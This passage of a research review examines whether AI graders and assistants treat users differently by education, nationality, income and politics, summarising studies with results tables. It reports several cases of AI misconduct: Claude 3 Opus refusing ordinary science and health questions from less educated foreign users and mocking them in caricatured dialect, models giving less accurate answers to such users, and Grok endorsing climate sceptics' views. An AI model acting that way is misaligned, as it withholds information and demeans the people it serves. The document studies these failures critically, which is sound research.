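Dong and colleagues also asked each model to rate its certainty from 1 to 100. On OpinionQA, GPT-4 was right in 80% of the 480 cases where its certainty was high (a threshold of 80) and 60% of the other 2,535, so one possible remedy is to accept only high-certainty guesses. On PRISM, its certainty seems to have had little to do with the user. The instructions said to give high numbers only when the profile contained strong evidence, yet GPT-4 was highly certain in 92 cases when the profile contained only a religion, compared with 120 when it had the full profile. It was right in 88% of those 92 cases, presumably because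 one reply was much better than the other.

People find such guesses about as hard as GPT-4 does. Thirty Americans read profiles of survey respondents and guessed their answers, with three people working on each of 300 items. Individually, they were right 60% of the time. Their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. Any two of them agreed about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The experiment used survey answers, so outsiders might be better or worse at guessing which AI reply a user likes. But if people and GPT-4 fail equally often, the most likely explanation is that the profiles contain too little information.

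Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found the same limit by a different method. On many language tasks, facts about the annotators explained less than 10% of the variation in their judgments. Large models predicted survey answers well when the answers depended strongly on such facts. Giving a model these facts had little effect when they predicted little.

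The gain on PRISM shrinks further when neither reply is obviously better. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a version of PRISM that keeps only difficult cases in which personal taste is likely to matter. Judges with demographic profiles were right about 54 to 55% of the time. On the same version, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that adding demographics raised accuracy from 52.0% to 53.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 54.0% to 54.2% for the 70B model. Gains that small could easily be chance. A reward model trained on what PRISM's participants liked in general, with no information about the individual, reached 63%.

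### Low accuracy can hide a stereotype

Dong and colleagues blame the poor results mainly on what they call persona sparsity, meaning the profile lacks the facts that matter for the question. They point out that it is hard to predict what someone likes to drink from knowing that the person is a doctor.

A grader with a sparse profile still has to choose between replies, and models rarely declared a tie even when the researchers allowed one. Suppose a 70-year-old widow who left school at 16 asks how interest rates affect her savings, and the grader sees two correct replies, one plain and one detailed. Her profile doesn't show how much she knows about money. The grader can compare the replies on their merits, or it can guess how much she knows from assumptions about old women who left school early.

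Low accuracy doesn't show whether a grader guessed at random or applied a stereotype. If older women prefer the plain reply 52% of the time and younger men prefer it 48% of the time, a grader that tosses a coin for everybody would have low accuracy, and so would one that always picks the plain reply for older women and the detailed one for younger men. Tailoring preference here means the plain reply's wins minus its losses, in percentage points.

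| | Right guesses | Tailoring preference, older women | Tailoring preference, younger men | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own choices | – | +4 | −4 | 8 |
| Coin-tossing grader | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotyping grader | 52% | +100 | −100 | 200 |

The second grader stereotypes as much as a grader can, with an excess of 192 points, but its accuracy is only 2 points above a coin toss. No grader that knows only these labels can be more accurate on average. A grader that picked the plain reply for a random 52% of older women and a random 48% of younger men would have an excess of zero but would be right only 50.1% of the time. A developer who chooses the most accurate grader could therefore end up with the one that stereotypes most.

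A researcher can tell such graders apart only by looking at which replies they pick for which users. With PRISM's data, one could count how often a judge picks the plainer reply for users with little schooling, and how often those users preferred it themselves. Dong and colleagues report only accuracy, although they warn that a judge's social biases could reinforce stereotypes. Their results are good evidence that graders guess badly from demographic profiles, but the errors could be stereotyped, random or a mixture.

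### Credit for looking personal

A grader may also prefer a tailored answer simply because the tailoring is easy to see. Most experiments on this use a person's interests, habits or stated preferences instead of group labels. They are still relevant because a grader that rewards any visible tailoring will also reward tailoring based on stereotypes.

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues started with real chats from WildChat, a public collection. A model extracted facts about each user, such as being a parent or writing software, and three annotators decided which facts should affect the answer to a new prompt. Five models then wrote personalized answers using only those facts. The annotators and the same five models compared each personalized answer with a generic one, rating their preference from 1 (strongly prefer generic) to 5 (strongly prefer personalized).

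| Who gives the ratings | Average rating | Correlation with people's average |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

The annotators saw little benefit from personalization, rating the personalized answer no better than the generic one 54.6% of the time. Every model gave higher ratings than the annotators did. Llama's were the highest, but they still tracked the annotators' ratings about as well as any model's did, because a judge can add nearly a point to every score and still rank the answers sensibly.

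The correlations are low, but the annotators didn't agree much with each other either, with an average correlation of 0.325 between them. A fourth annotator who agreed with each of them that much would have a correlation of roughly 0.44 with their average. The best judges are slightly below that, and Qwen and Gemma are far below it.

To test whether judges reward visible personalization, the researchers had GPT-5.4 find the answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, then compared their average ratings with those of the other answers. People rated answers with a mention 0.03 points higher, which is practically no difference. GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.39 points lower, while the open-weight judges generally rated them higher.

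Answers with and without mentions may differ in other ways, so a gap in one judge's ratings could partly reflect quality. But people and models rated the same answers, and a difference in quality should have affected both. Since people were indifferent to mentions, Claude's penalty for them looks like a bias rather than a response to quality. The penalty also matches how Claude writes, since only 5% of its personalized answers contained such a mention.

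The people whose chats are in WildChat never saw the answers, so none of these ratings came from them. Someone who once told a chatbot about their asthma might welcome a mention of it that a stranger finds pointless, or might find it creepier than the stranger does.

The profiles can contain guesses. Annotators doubted or rejected 1,225 of the facts the model had extracted from WildChat and three artificial collections. GPT-5.4 sorted their reasons, and the most common was overgeneralization, at 54%. For example, the model concluded from a single translation request that the user was learning French. A grader that receives such a profile may treat the guess as a fact, even if it makes no guesses of its own.

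### Pretending to know the user

Zhang's team at least gave the writing models some real information. In the test from the style benchmark *APM* that produced the 369% rise in personalization scores, the writing model had none. Qwen3.5 27B answered 100 prompts three times: with no special instructions, with instructions to write as if it knew the user well, and with instructions to be warm. gpt-oss-120b scored the answers for overall quality and for personalization. It scored personalization without a profile, with a random list of traits, and with an invented biography from a collection that mirrors the US population. The scale ran from 1 to 10, though some of the published averages are below 1.

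| Instructions to the writer | Quality | Personalization: no profile | Personalization: random traits | Personalization: invented biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Write as if you know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |

The jump from 1.90 to 8.89 is less serious than it looks, because a judge without a profile can assess only whether an answer looks personal, and these answers did. When the judge had a profile, the pretence raised scores by only 0.6 points with the traits and 1.0 with the biography. Those gains should still have been zero, because the writer knew nothing about the user, and the judge rated the answers worse overall with the pretence.

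The warm answers are more relevant to stereotyped scoring. With the list of traits, warmth raised the personalization score by 0.7 points, slightly more than the pretence did. A judge that treats warmth as a sign of a good fit might score affectionate answers higher whenever it has a user's profile, whether or not that user wants affection. The test can't show whether the increase would be larger for a pensioner than for a student, because the researchers chose the profiles at random and published only averages.

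To make stereotypes useless, the benchmark links the traits of simulated users to style preferences at random and changes the links from run to run. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers in one run and unpersuasive ones in the next, so a model that assumes what enthusiastic people like gains nothing on average. It has to learn each user's tastes from earlier conversations. But the method also removes any real link between traits and tastes, so it can't show whether a particular assumption was right.

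### Planted errors

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges notice when an answer misuses what a user has said. Its 403 artificial conversations contain stated needs and preferences rather than group labels. Each conversation comes with two answers, one that uses the information properly and one with a planted error. The judge reads the conversation and one answer, then decides whether the answer uses the information properly, too little or too much.

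An answer that makes too little use of information about the user might recommend a gym's snack bar to a mother who has repeatedly said that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy. An answer that makes too much use of it might apply a user's rule about never seeing tribute bands to a choice of restaurant. A third kind of error is to use outdated information or give information the wrong weight. For answers with this third error, a verdict of either "too little use" or "too much use" counts as correct, since they usually neglect one fact while overusing another.

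Two graduate students did the same task on 100 of the conversations. The table shows how many planted errors each judge caught and how often each wrongly faulted a good answer.

| Judge | Too little | Too much | Misapplied | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |
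| People (average of two) | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |

Among the model judges, Kimi caught the most errors but also faulted a quarter of the good answers, while Qwen rarely faulted anything. People were far better than any of these models at noticing when an answer had ignored the user. Kimi and GLM-5 were better than people at detecting too much personalization, but they also raised more false alarms.

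Of the answers in the full set that made too little use of the user's information, judges said that 26.6% made too much. A developer who trusted those verdicts would reduce personalization where users needed more of it. Marking the relevant parts of the conversation hardly helped, which suggests that the judges could find the information but misjudged how much it should count.

Two of the planted errors resemble stereotyping. In one, the answer attributes a preference to the user without good evidence. For example, a parent planning a birthday party says that budget is not a concern, but the answer keeps costs low because the parent once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas. Kimi, GLM-5 and DeepSeek caught 86 to 91% of these errors. This is encouraging, but the answers included their reasoning, and judges caught about 75% of the errors even without seeing the earlier conversation. If an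 answer left out the difficult part because the user is old, without explaining why, a judge would have much less to notice.

The other error gives a true but minor fact too much weight. In one example, a user with severe social anxiety urgently needs a dermatologist. She insists on private appointments and would prefer a woman if possible, but the answer puts the practitioner's sex first. Judges missed most of these errors. Kimi caught 43%, and the other three caught 11 to 28%. A group label in a profile is often true but only slightly relevant, so this weakness may carry over to demographic profiles. Nobody has tested this by planting the same error with a label such as "left school at 16".

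The judges did much better when they saw both answers together, choosing the good one in 89% of pairs. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, they gave the good answer the higher score in only 63% of pairs. Nearly all the rest were ties, so they seldom scored the faulty answer higher.

In a test on 50 conversations, the researchers deleted the passages in which the user stated the relevant need or preference. False alarms on good answers rose from 12% to 68%, because the judges no longer knew why the answers were written that way. A grader with an incomplete profile could similarly mark down an answer that fits the user well. If the profile records that a user left school at 16 but omits that they keep bees, a detailed answer about swarming may look like a mistake.

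### Predicting people from their own past choices

A user's past choices should predict their preferences better than demographic facts do. In *P-GenRM*, a record of the user's past preferences raised accuracy on the difficult version of PRISM from 52.0% to 56.2% for the smaller Llama model and from 54.0% to 57.1% for the larger one. These gains of 3 to 4 points are modest, but demographics had added 1 point at most.

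He, Qi and colleagues (2026) also collected people's reasons in *PERSONAJUDGE*. They had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot replies and say which was more helpful, or which was more harmless, or answer "neutral". Afterwards the annotators watched a replay of their own work and explained their thinking aloud. The study used no demographic attributes, and the annotators judged replies to other people's questions, so it tests how well a model can imitate a particular grader.

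Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, matched an annotator's choice on harmlessness 48.2% of the time when given no information about the annotator. This rose to 58.1% when it was given eight of that person's earlier judgments and the reasons for them. On helpfulness, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 55.8%.

These results are for the setup that He and colleagues recommend as the best of 64. The setups varied the model, the number of examples and what the examples contained. Across all 64, the average gains were 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. Of everything the researchers added, reasons helped the most, while records of clicks and scrolling usually made the predictions worse.

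Some of the gain comes from knowing the individual. Examples from the right person gave better predictions than examples from somebody else, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But the method didn't reliably beat the much cruder one of guessing whichever of the three options the person picks most often. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the method was right about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. It also did worse for annotators who often disagreed with the others, so it would help an evaluator least with the people whose tastes are unusual.

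The reasons are also slow to collect. Each explanation took about five minutes, so eight examples took a person around 40 minutes, whereas a user can say in a few seconds that they want detailed answers.

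## Answers given to users described as less educated, foreign or non-native

Several teams have audited the answers models write for users who left school early, come from abroad or speak English as a second language. These audits show which stereotyped answers models write, and so which ones a grader could reward or penalize. They can't reveal stereotyped scoring, because they don't test the graders.

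### Wrong answers and refusals

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether models give some users less accurate information. The idea came from Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), who used "sandbagging" to mean endorsing misconceptions when the user seems less educated. (AI safety researchers now mostly use it to mean deliberately doing badly on a test.) According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the earlier team compared only "very educated" with "very uneducated" users and didn't report how the models answered when given no information about the user. Without that baseline, a gap could mean worse answers for uneducated users or better ones for educated users.

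The new study tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. Each question came after a short first-person biography of the user, or no biography as a baseline. The correct answers were the same for every user. One biography described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist, and another an Indian astrophysicist with imperfect English. The less educated users were Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, and Alexei, from a Russian village.

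On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they were given no biography. On SciQ, Claude's accuracy also fell for less educated users, while GPT-4's small drops were not significant. Overall, accuracy fell most for Alexei, who is both less educated and a non-native speaker.

These biographies differ in more than education. Jimmy fishes and whittles wood, and the neuroscientist plays the violin. So the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording, in which only the education differed. Both people in one pair were American, and both in the other were Iranian. These are the shares of SciQ questions each model got right.

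| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Education made almost no difference to GPT-4's scores. Claude scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the educated one, and 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the educated one. Llama scored below its baseline with every biography, but it did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. The biography itself seems to have distracted Llama, so its 14-point drop from the baseline for the less educated American could be mistaken for prejudice if viewed alone.

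A user's country alone had little consistent effect. When the biographies were based on those of real doctoral students, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no significant differences between American, Iranian and Chinese users. On TruthfulQA, Claude was less accurate for the educated Iranian users than when it was given no biography, but more accurate for the educated Chinese users.

Claude's refusals follow a similar pattern. It declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% with no biography. The rate was 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for educated foreigners, so neither trait alone raised the rate much. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of questions from every kind of user. Refusals count as incorrect, so part of Claude's drop in accuracy comes from facts it withheld.

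Claude withheld answers on topics including nuclear power, anatomy, women's health, drugs and the September 11 attacks. When a user from a Russian village asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that this had nothing to do with fishing, cars or village life and suggested changing the subject. It answered the same question correctly for other users. The model may have learned some of this caution in safety training and applied it to the wrong people. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two newer open models also refused more often when users said they were Black, but not when they wrote in a Black dialect.

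Some of the wrong answers may also have come from role-play. Claude answered a question about amniotic eggs in Jimmy's own voice, saying "My schoolin' mostly focused on more practical things". The prompt was a first-person biography followed by a question, and nothing in it said that the biography belonged to the user. Claude may have taken it as a character to play, and a character with little schooling would get science questions wrong. Those errors would then be a persona effect, like ChatGPT 3.5's poor scores when it played a disabled person, rather than a judgment about what Jimmy should hear. But the reply about fishing and village life clearly addressed the user, so role-play can't explain all the replies.

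Poole-Dayan's team acknowledges that the generated biographies are caricatures and may exaggerate the results. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a question.

### What newer models do

In February 2026, MIT News reported that leading AI models perform worse for these users, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings the following month. The models tested were well behind the leading ones by then, so the result is best read as a finding about models from 2024.

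Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, come closest to repeating the test on newer models. They replaced the biographies with plain statements of identity, using wording that earlier research had found models would not mistake for a description of themselves. The 18 identities included people with a high-school, college or doctoral education. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on TruthfulQA differed by up to 3.8 points between identities. On average, an identity's score was about 0.9 points, or roughly seven questions, from the mean.

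The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using Llama's internal activity. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 86 to 87% whoever was asking. Llama apparently still encoded the facts but was less likely to choose the true answers for some users.

Of the six kinds of identity tested, education affected factual accuracy the most. But the bias score ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether people with less schooling got worse answers. One large effect appeared on a harder general-knowledge exam, where gpt-oss-20B's accuracy for a typical identity differed from its average by about 4.5 points. All three models tested are open-weight and fairly small, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

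*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions that described a situation and asked what the person in it would feel. The researchers removed questions whose answers might vary between groups, which left 33. They put a profile of the user into the model's memory. Each of the 30 users had two profiles, an advantaged one with money and connections and a disadvantaged one without them.

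| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Six models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, by 1 to 5 points. Qwen2.5 7B was about 7 points more accurate for disadvantaged users, and the other eight showed no significant difference. Including a user profile can also distract a model. Llama 3.2 lost 20 points when given an advantaged user's profile, and fewer than 3 more when the user was disadvantaged. Claude's scores with the two profiles differed by less than one question out of 33.

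These questions are about other people, so the user's wealth shouldn't affect the answers. When Fang and colleagues read the reasoning behind wrong answers, they found that most models had used details of the user's profile when analyzing the other person.

Users may also get worse answers because of how they write, even if the model is given no biography of them. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real Chinese requests for help with writing and had a model translate each into English at several levels of fluency. They collected answers from 34 open-weight models. A separate model graded the answers on a five-point scale, using a good translation of each request as a guide to what the user had meant.

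The researchers rated the English on qualities such as content, vocabulary, grammar and spelling, each on a four-point scale. Each extra point on a quality came with answers that were 0.04 to 0.14 points better. Moving one quality from the bottom of its scale to the top would therefore add roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points, compared with about 0.2 for making the model ten times larger.

Requests with weak "content" probably get worse answers because they are vague or leave things out, which gives the model less information, and not because of a stereotype. Grammar is a better test of stereotyping, because bad grammar suggests a non-native speaker without hiding much of the meaning. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings, those with better grammar got slightly worse answers. We would expect the opposite if the models had been penalizing users for seeming foreign.

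A user's writing can also indicate their race and age. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models applied different standards of medical care to users of different ethnicities who described the same symptoms.

The effect persists in several models from 2025, but the gaps are much smaller than those Claude 3 Opus showed for the less educated Iranian user. The later studies tested newer models and also used less lurid user descriptions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from each change.

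### Mockery and sympathy

The 2024 audit also included a manual check of the refusals for condescending, patronizing or mocking language. Such language appeared in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, but in less than 1% of its refusals to educated users and of the other two models' refusals. One reply began, "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words you're throwin' around there!" Others opened with a stage direction announcing simple, broken English.

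Only a very bad grader would reward these replies, which are rude and mostly don't answer the question. Milder changes of tone are harder to judge. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 play a doctor telling a patient about a diagnosis. The 156 prompts varied the patient's age, sex, region, education and illness. Both models then rated how far each speech shared the patient's feelings, from 1 to 3. Speeches to patients with a medical degree scored lower than those to patients who had at most finished high school.

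The judges saw the original prompt, which identified the patient, along with the speech, so the lower scores may partly reflect assumptions about doctors. The results for age support this possibility. GPT-4o rated speeches to children and old people as showing more feeling than those to the middle-aged (about 2.8 to 3.0, against 2.1 to 2.6), but age made no significant difference when Claude was the judge.

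Yao and colleagues conclude that the age bias came from how GPT-4o judges. If so, GPT-4o gave extra credit because of a patient's age, but Claude may instead have missed a real difference in warmth. Having GPT-4o rate the same speeches with the patient's age deleted would show which explanation is right.

### Simpler words

The same speeches were much simpler when written for less educated patients. By one common readability formula, Claude wrote at about a grade 6.8 level for patients with a high-school education or less, and 12.1 for patients with a medical degree. GPT-4o's range was narrower, from 8.3 to 11.2. The patient's region and sex made no consistent difference.

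A small part of this is due to children, since the patients aged 8 and 12 were all in the lowest education group and accounted for 12 of its 60 prompts. Even if Claude had spoken to them at a third-grade level, its average for the adults in that group would still have been below grade 8.

Simplification may well be an improvement here. American health authorities recommend writing for patients at or below a sixth-grade reading level, whatever their education. Claude came close to that level only for the least educated patients, so by that standard the university graduates got worse speeches. A grader who preferred the plain speech for every patient would not be stereotyping.

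For an engineering student, the difficult part of an answer may be what the student needs to learn. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave four models profiles of Indian and American students and had them explain problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In a second task, the models chose among ready-made problems and solutions of varying difficulty, much as in the study by Weissburg and colleagues.

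Income had a significant effect in all four models. GPT-4o-mini's explanations of problems from India's engineering entrance exam had an average reading level of 11.2 for American students with high incomes and 10.6 for those with low incomes. For Indian students the gap was about 0.4 grades. GPT-4o-mini also wrote explanations about 0.8 grades simpler for disabled American students, but GPT-OSS 20B wrote harder ones for disabled Indian students. Indian students taught in Hindi or a regional language also got simpler explanations than those taught in English. The effects of caste, race and gender were mostly not significant.

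The study reports a gap of 2.55 grades between the most privileged and the most marginalized students. This figure needs some caution because the researchers sampled 100 profiles per country from about 5,000 possible combinations, so few profiles sit at either extreme. The study also reports a gap of about 2.6 grades between English-medium and Hindi- or regional-medium students at India's elite institutes of technology. A gap from one attribute can't be larger than the full range between students, so the two figures must come from different comparisons.

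Reading level is also a poor measure of the quality of a physics lesson. In one published example, a rich student at an elite institute and a poor, disabled student from a rural area ask about a lamp and a capacitor in series. The first student's explanation has a reading level of 18.7 and the second's 8.4. Both subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get the capacitor's voltage, which is wrong for alternating current; the correct figure is about 173 volts. The second explanation also spends much of its limited length on basic definitions and, according to the researchers, doesn't reach the more advanced steps, so that student gets less of the solution as well as simpler language.

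### Names in real ChatGPT conversations

All these users are invented, and most of the descriptions are blunt. OpenAI studied a much weaker cue, the user's first name. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took 1.1 million opening messages that subscribers had sent to ChatGPT, stored a different first name in the model's memory and generated new answers. At the time, ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats.

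GPT-4o compared the answers and found no significant difference in quality, including accuracy and clarity, between male and female names or between names typical of four racial groups. On random messages, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 pairs of answers, after the researchers subtracted pairs that went against the stereotype. The highest rate was above 2%, in stories written by an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

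When GPT-4o compared two answers to the same message, it judged the language simpler in the one for the female name slightly more than half the time (52.1%, with ties split evenly). Its judgments of simplicity matched people's only moderately (a correlation of 0.48), and the researchers think people would see even less difference.

An accidental finding by Eloundou and colleagues also shows that a group label can outweigh the content of the answers a model is grading. At first they told GPT-4o which answer had gone to a woman and which to a man, and it classified nearly every difference as a harmful stereotype. It often did the same when they swapped the labels on the same answers. Hiding the groups gave more sensible results. GPT-4o penalized differences here rather than rewarding them, but its task was to look for stereotypes.

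The study is good evidence that a first name has little effect on the average ChatGPT answer. It is much weaker evidence about education or nationality, because names reveal little about schooling and the researchers compared only gender and race.

### Comparing the sizes

The studies use different scales, but a few results side by side give some idea of what matters.

| Study and model | Comparison | Outcome | Difference |
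|---|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus | More and less educated Iranian | Science questions right | 25.5 points |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues, GPT-4 | More and less educated Iranian | Science questions right | 0.6 points |
| Fang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Advantaged and disadvantaged user | Emotion questions right | 2.7 points |
| Yao and colleagues, Claude 3.7 | Medical degree and high school or less | Reading level | 5.3 grades |
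| Gupta and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | High- and low-income American | Reading level | 0.6 grades |
| Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Female and male name | Which answer is simpler | 52.1% to 47.9% |

We can put the last two rows on roughly the same scale. *Compounding Disadvantage* reports its effects as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random explanation for a low-income student is simpler than a random one for a high-income student with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal treatment would give 50%. For the American students, $d$ is 0.30, which gives 58%. The largest income effect, 0.81, gives 72% and comes from the task of choosing a difficulty level, with Qwen 2.5 32B in the role of the student. A female name gives 52%.

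Models simplify most when the description is direct evidence of what the user can follow, such as whether a user asking about a diagnosis has a medical degree. Income is weaker evidence, and a name is almost no evidence. This ordering is reasonable, but the large losses of accuracy are not.

### Could biased scores produce these answers?

One suspected cause is the scoring that developers use in training. The invented scores in the opening table show how this could happen. For a less educated user, the grader gave the simplified answer 8 and the standard answer 6. Less educated users themselves gave the simplified answer 7 and the standard answer 7.5.

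Suppose a developer generates a standard and a simplified answer for every less educated user and trains the model on whichever scores higher. The simplified answer scores higher every time, so the average score is 8 instead of the 6 that standard answers would get. The developer sees a clear improvement, but the users' own rating falls from 7.5 to 7. Graduates still get the standard answer, which they prefer, so they have no reason to complain.

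Real training is usually less absolute. A common method raises the score while penalizing the model for moving too far from its original habits. In the ideal case, the odds of a simplified answer change like this:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{P(d)/\beta}$$

$P(d)$ is the grader's tailoring preference for a user with description $d$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model originally simplifies 20% of its answers to everyone, the old odds are 0.25. With $\beta = 1$, training has these effects:

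| User | Simplified answers before training | After training on the grader's scores | After training on users' own scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 20% | 65% | 13% |
| Graduate | 20% | 1% | 2% |

A model that treated both groups alike now simplifies most of its answers to less educated users. With a heavier penalty ($\beta = 2$), the grader's scores would still double the share of simplified answers for these users, from 20% to 40%.

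A grader can score answers differently by education only if it knows or guesses the user's education. Otherwise it gives the same pair of answers the same scores for every user, and training can then shrink an existing gap. Suppose the model simplifies 20% of answers for less educated users and 5% for graduates, and a grader with no information about the users prefers the standard answer by 2 points. By the same formula, training lowers those shares to about 3% and 1%.

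OpenAI's study found something like this second case. It compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterwards across a selection of tasks. Before this stage, GPT-4o-mini answered the message "44:4" with a remark about infants for a user named Melissa and one about chromosomes for a user named Anthony. Afterwards it told both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11. A grader that rewards correct arithmetic would remove that difference without using gender.

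This is evidence against the simple explanation that scoring creates the bias. That explanation could still hold for education, because the researchers varied only names and measured harmful stereotypes rather than simplification. They also say that other safeguards may have contributed to the improvement.

Fang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training on judged answers can change how a model treats different users. To reduce bias, they had a judge check whether answers were correct and whether the user's profile had influenced them, then used a reward model to filter the resulting pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After training on 500 pairs, Gemma 2 2B's 5.5-point gap in favor of privileged users became a 2.3-point gap in favor of disadvantaged ones. The gap in Qwen3 1.7B shrank from 1.7 to 0.4 points. If a few hundred pairs can reverse a gap, pairs from a biased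 judge could presumably create one, but the team didn't test this. The preferred answers were also correct and the rejected ones wrong, so better overall accuracy may explain part of the change.

Haq and Saldías cite research by Mire and colleagues in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on average with texts in African American Language and often scored such texts lower. Training on these scores could push a model towards standard English for everyone. The research concerns the dialect of the text, though, rather than who asked the question.

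Poole-Dayan's team suggests a different explanation, taken from Perez and colleagues, though it is a guess the team didn't test. People who know little about a subject may give higher ratings to answers that confirm what they already believe. If they both ask the questions and rate the answers, a model could learn to link their way of writing with their misconceptions. No grader would be stereotyping anyone, because the users would be the graders. The mistake would be treating popularity as a measure of truth, as with the users who prefer to hear that smoking is harmless.

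The caricatured answers may come from a model's initial training in predicting text rather than from scoring. A story about a man like Jimmy is likely to contain dialect and mistakes, and the reply in Jimmy's voice looks more like a continuation of such a story than like anything a grader would reward. Scoring is more likely to explain Claude's refusals, since a grader could easily prefer a cautious reply when the user seems unlikely to understand the subject. In one refusal, Claude said that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

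Linking such a refusal to scoring would require evidence that the graders used in training knew the user's background and scored the refusal above the correct answer because of it. None of these studies examined the scores used to train Claude 3 Opus, the model with the worst results, so this explanation remains conjecture for that model.

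## Answers and scores when the user's politics are known

People choose a party partly for its positions, so a party label is better evidence of someone's opinions than age or gender is. But it still leaves many of their opinions uncertain. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a single left–right dimension accounts for 32% of the variation in American voters' answers to 46 policy questions. A party label also doesn't change which answers to factual questions are correct.

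In most of the research here, models write answers or fill in questionnaires for a user with known politics. Very little of it concerns grading.

An answer's framing, stance or factual claims can change to suit a user's politics. Suppose a city raised its minimum wage, after which low-paid workers earned 20% more per hour and 12% of small businesses moved operations elsewhere. A conservative asks whether the raise was a good idea. If the framing changed, the answer would start with the businesses but still give both figures. If the stance changed, it would conclude that the raise was a mistake. If the factual claims changed, it would deny that earnings rose. Leaving out the 20% is harder to classify, because every sentence in the answer could be true and the reader would still be misinformed.

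A grader can reasonably reward framing that users like, but it should never reward false claims. Scoring an answer's stance is harder. Users who ask for the best argument for their own side should get it, but if they ask for the model's own opinion, the answer shouldn't depend on who they are.

### Opinions move more than facts

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The users differed only in the views they revealed before asking a question and pressing twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 to 10. On abortion, where 10 means legal in all cases, GPT-5.5's average score rose from 4.8 for strongly conservative users to 8.4 for strongly liberal ones. On climate change, where 10 is the scientific consensus, GPT-5.5 averaged 10 for every group, and the averages for Claude, DeepSeek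 and Mistral barely varied.

Grok 4.3's climate answers averaged 9.6 when the user had revealed nothing and 6.8 when the user was strongly sceptical. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics took their side and called the warming mostly natural. Answers to users who strongly accepted the science averaged 8.4, which is also below 9.6, so part of the drop may come from having a political conversation first rather than from agreeing with the user. Google's Gemma 4 kept to the consensus but took no position in more than 40% of its answers to sceptics, so they were less likely to hear the science from it.

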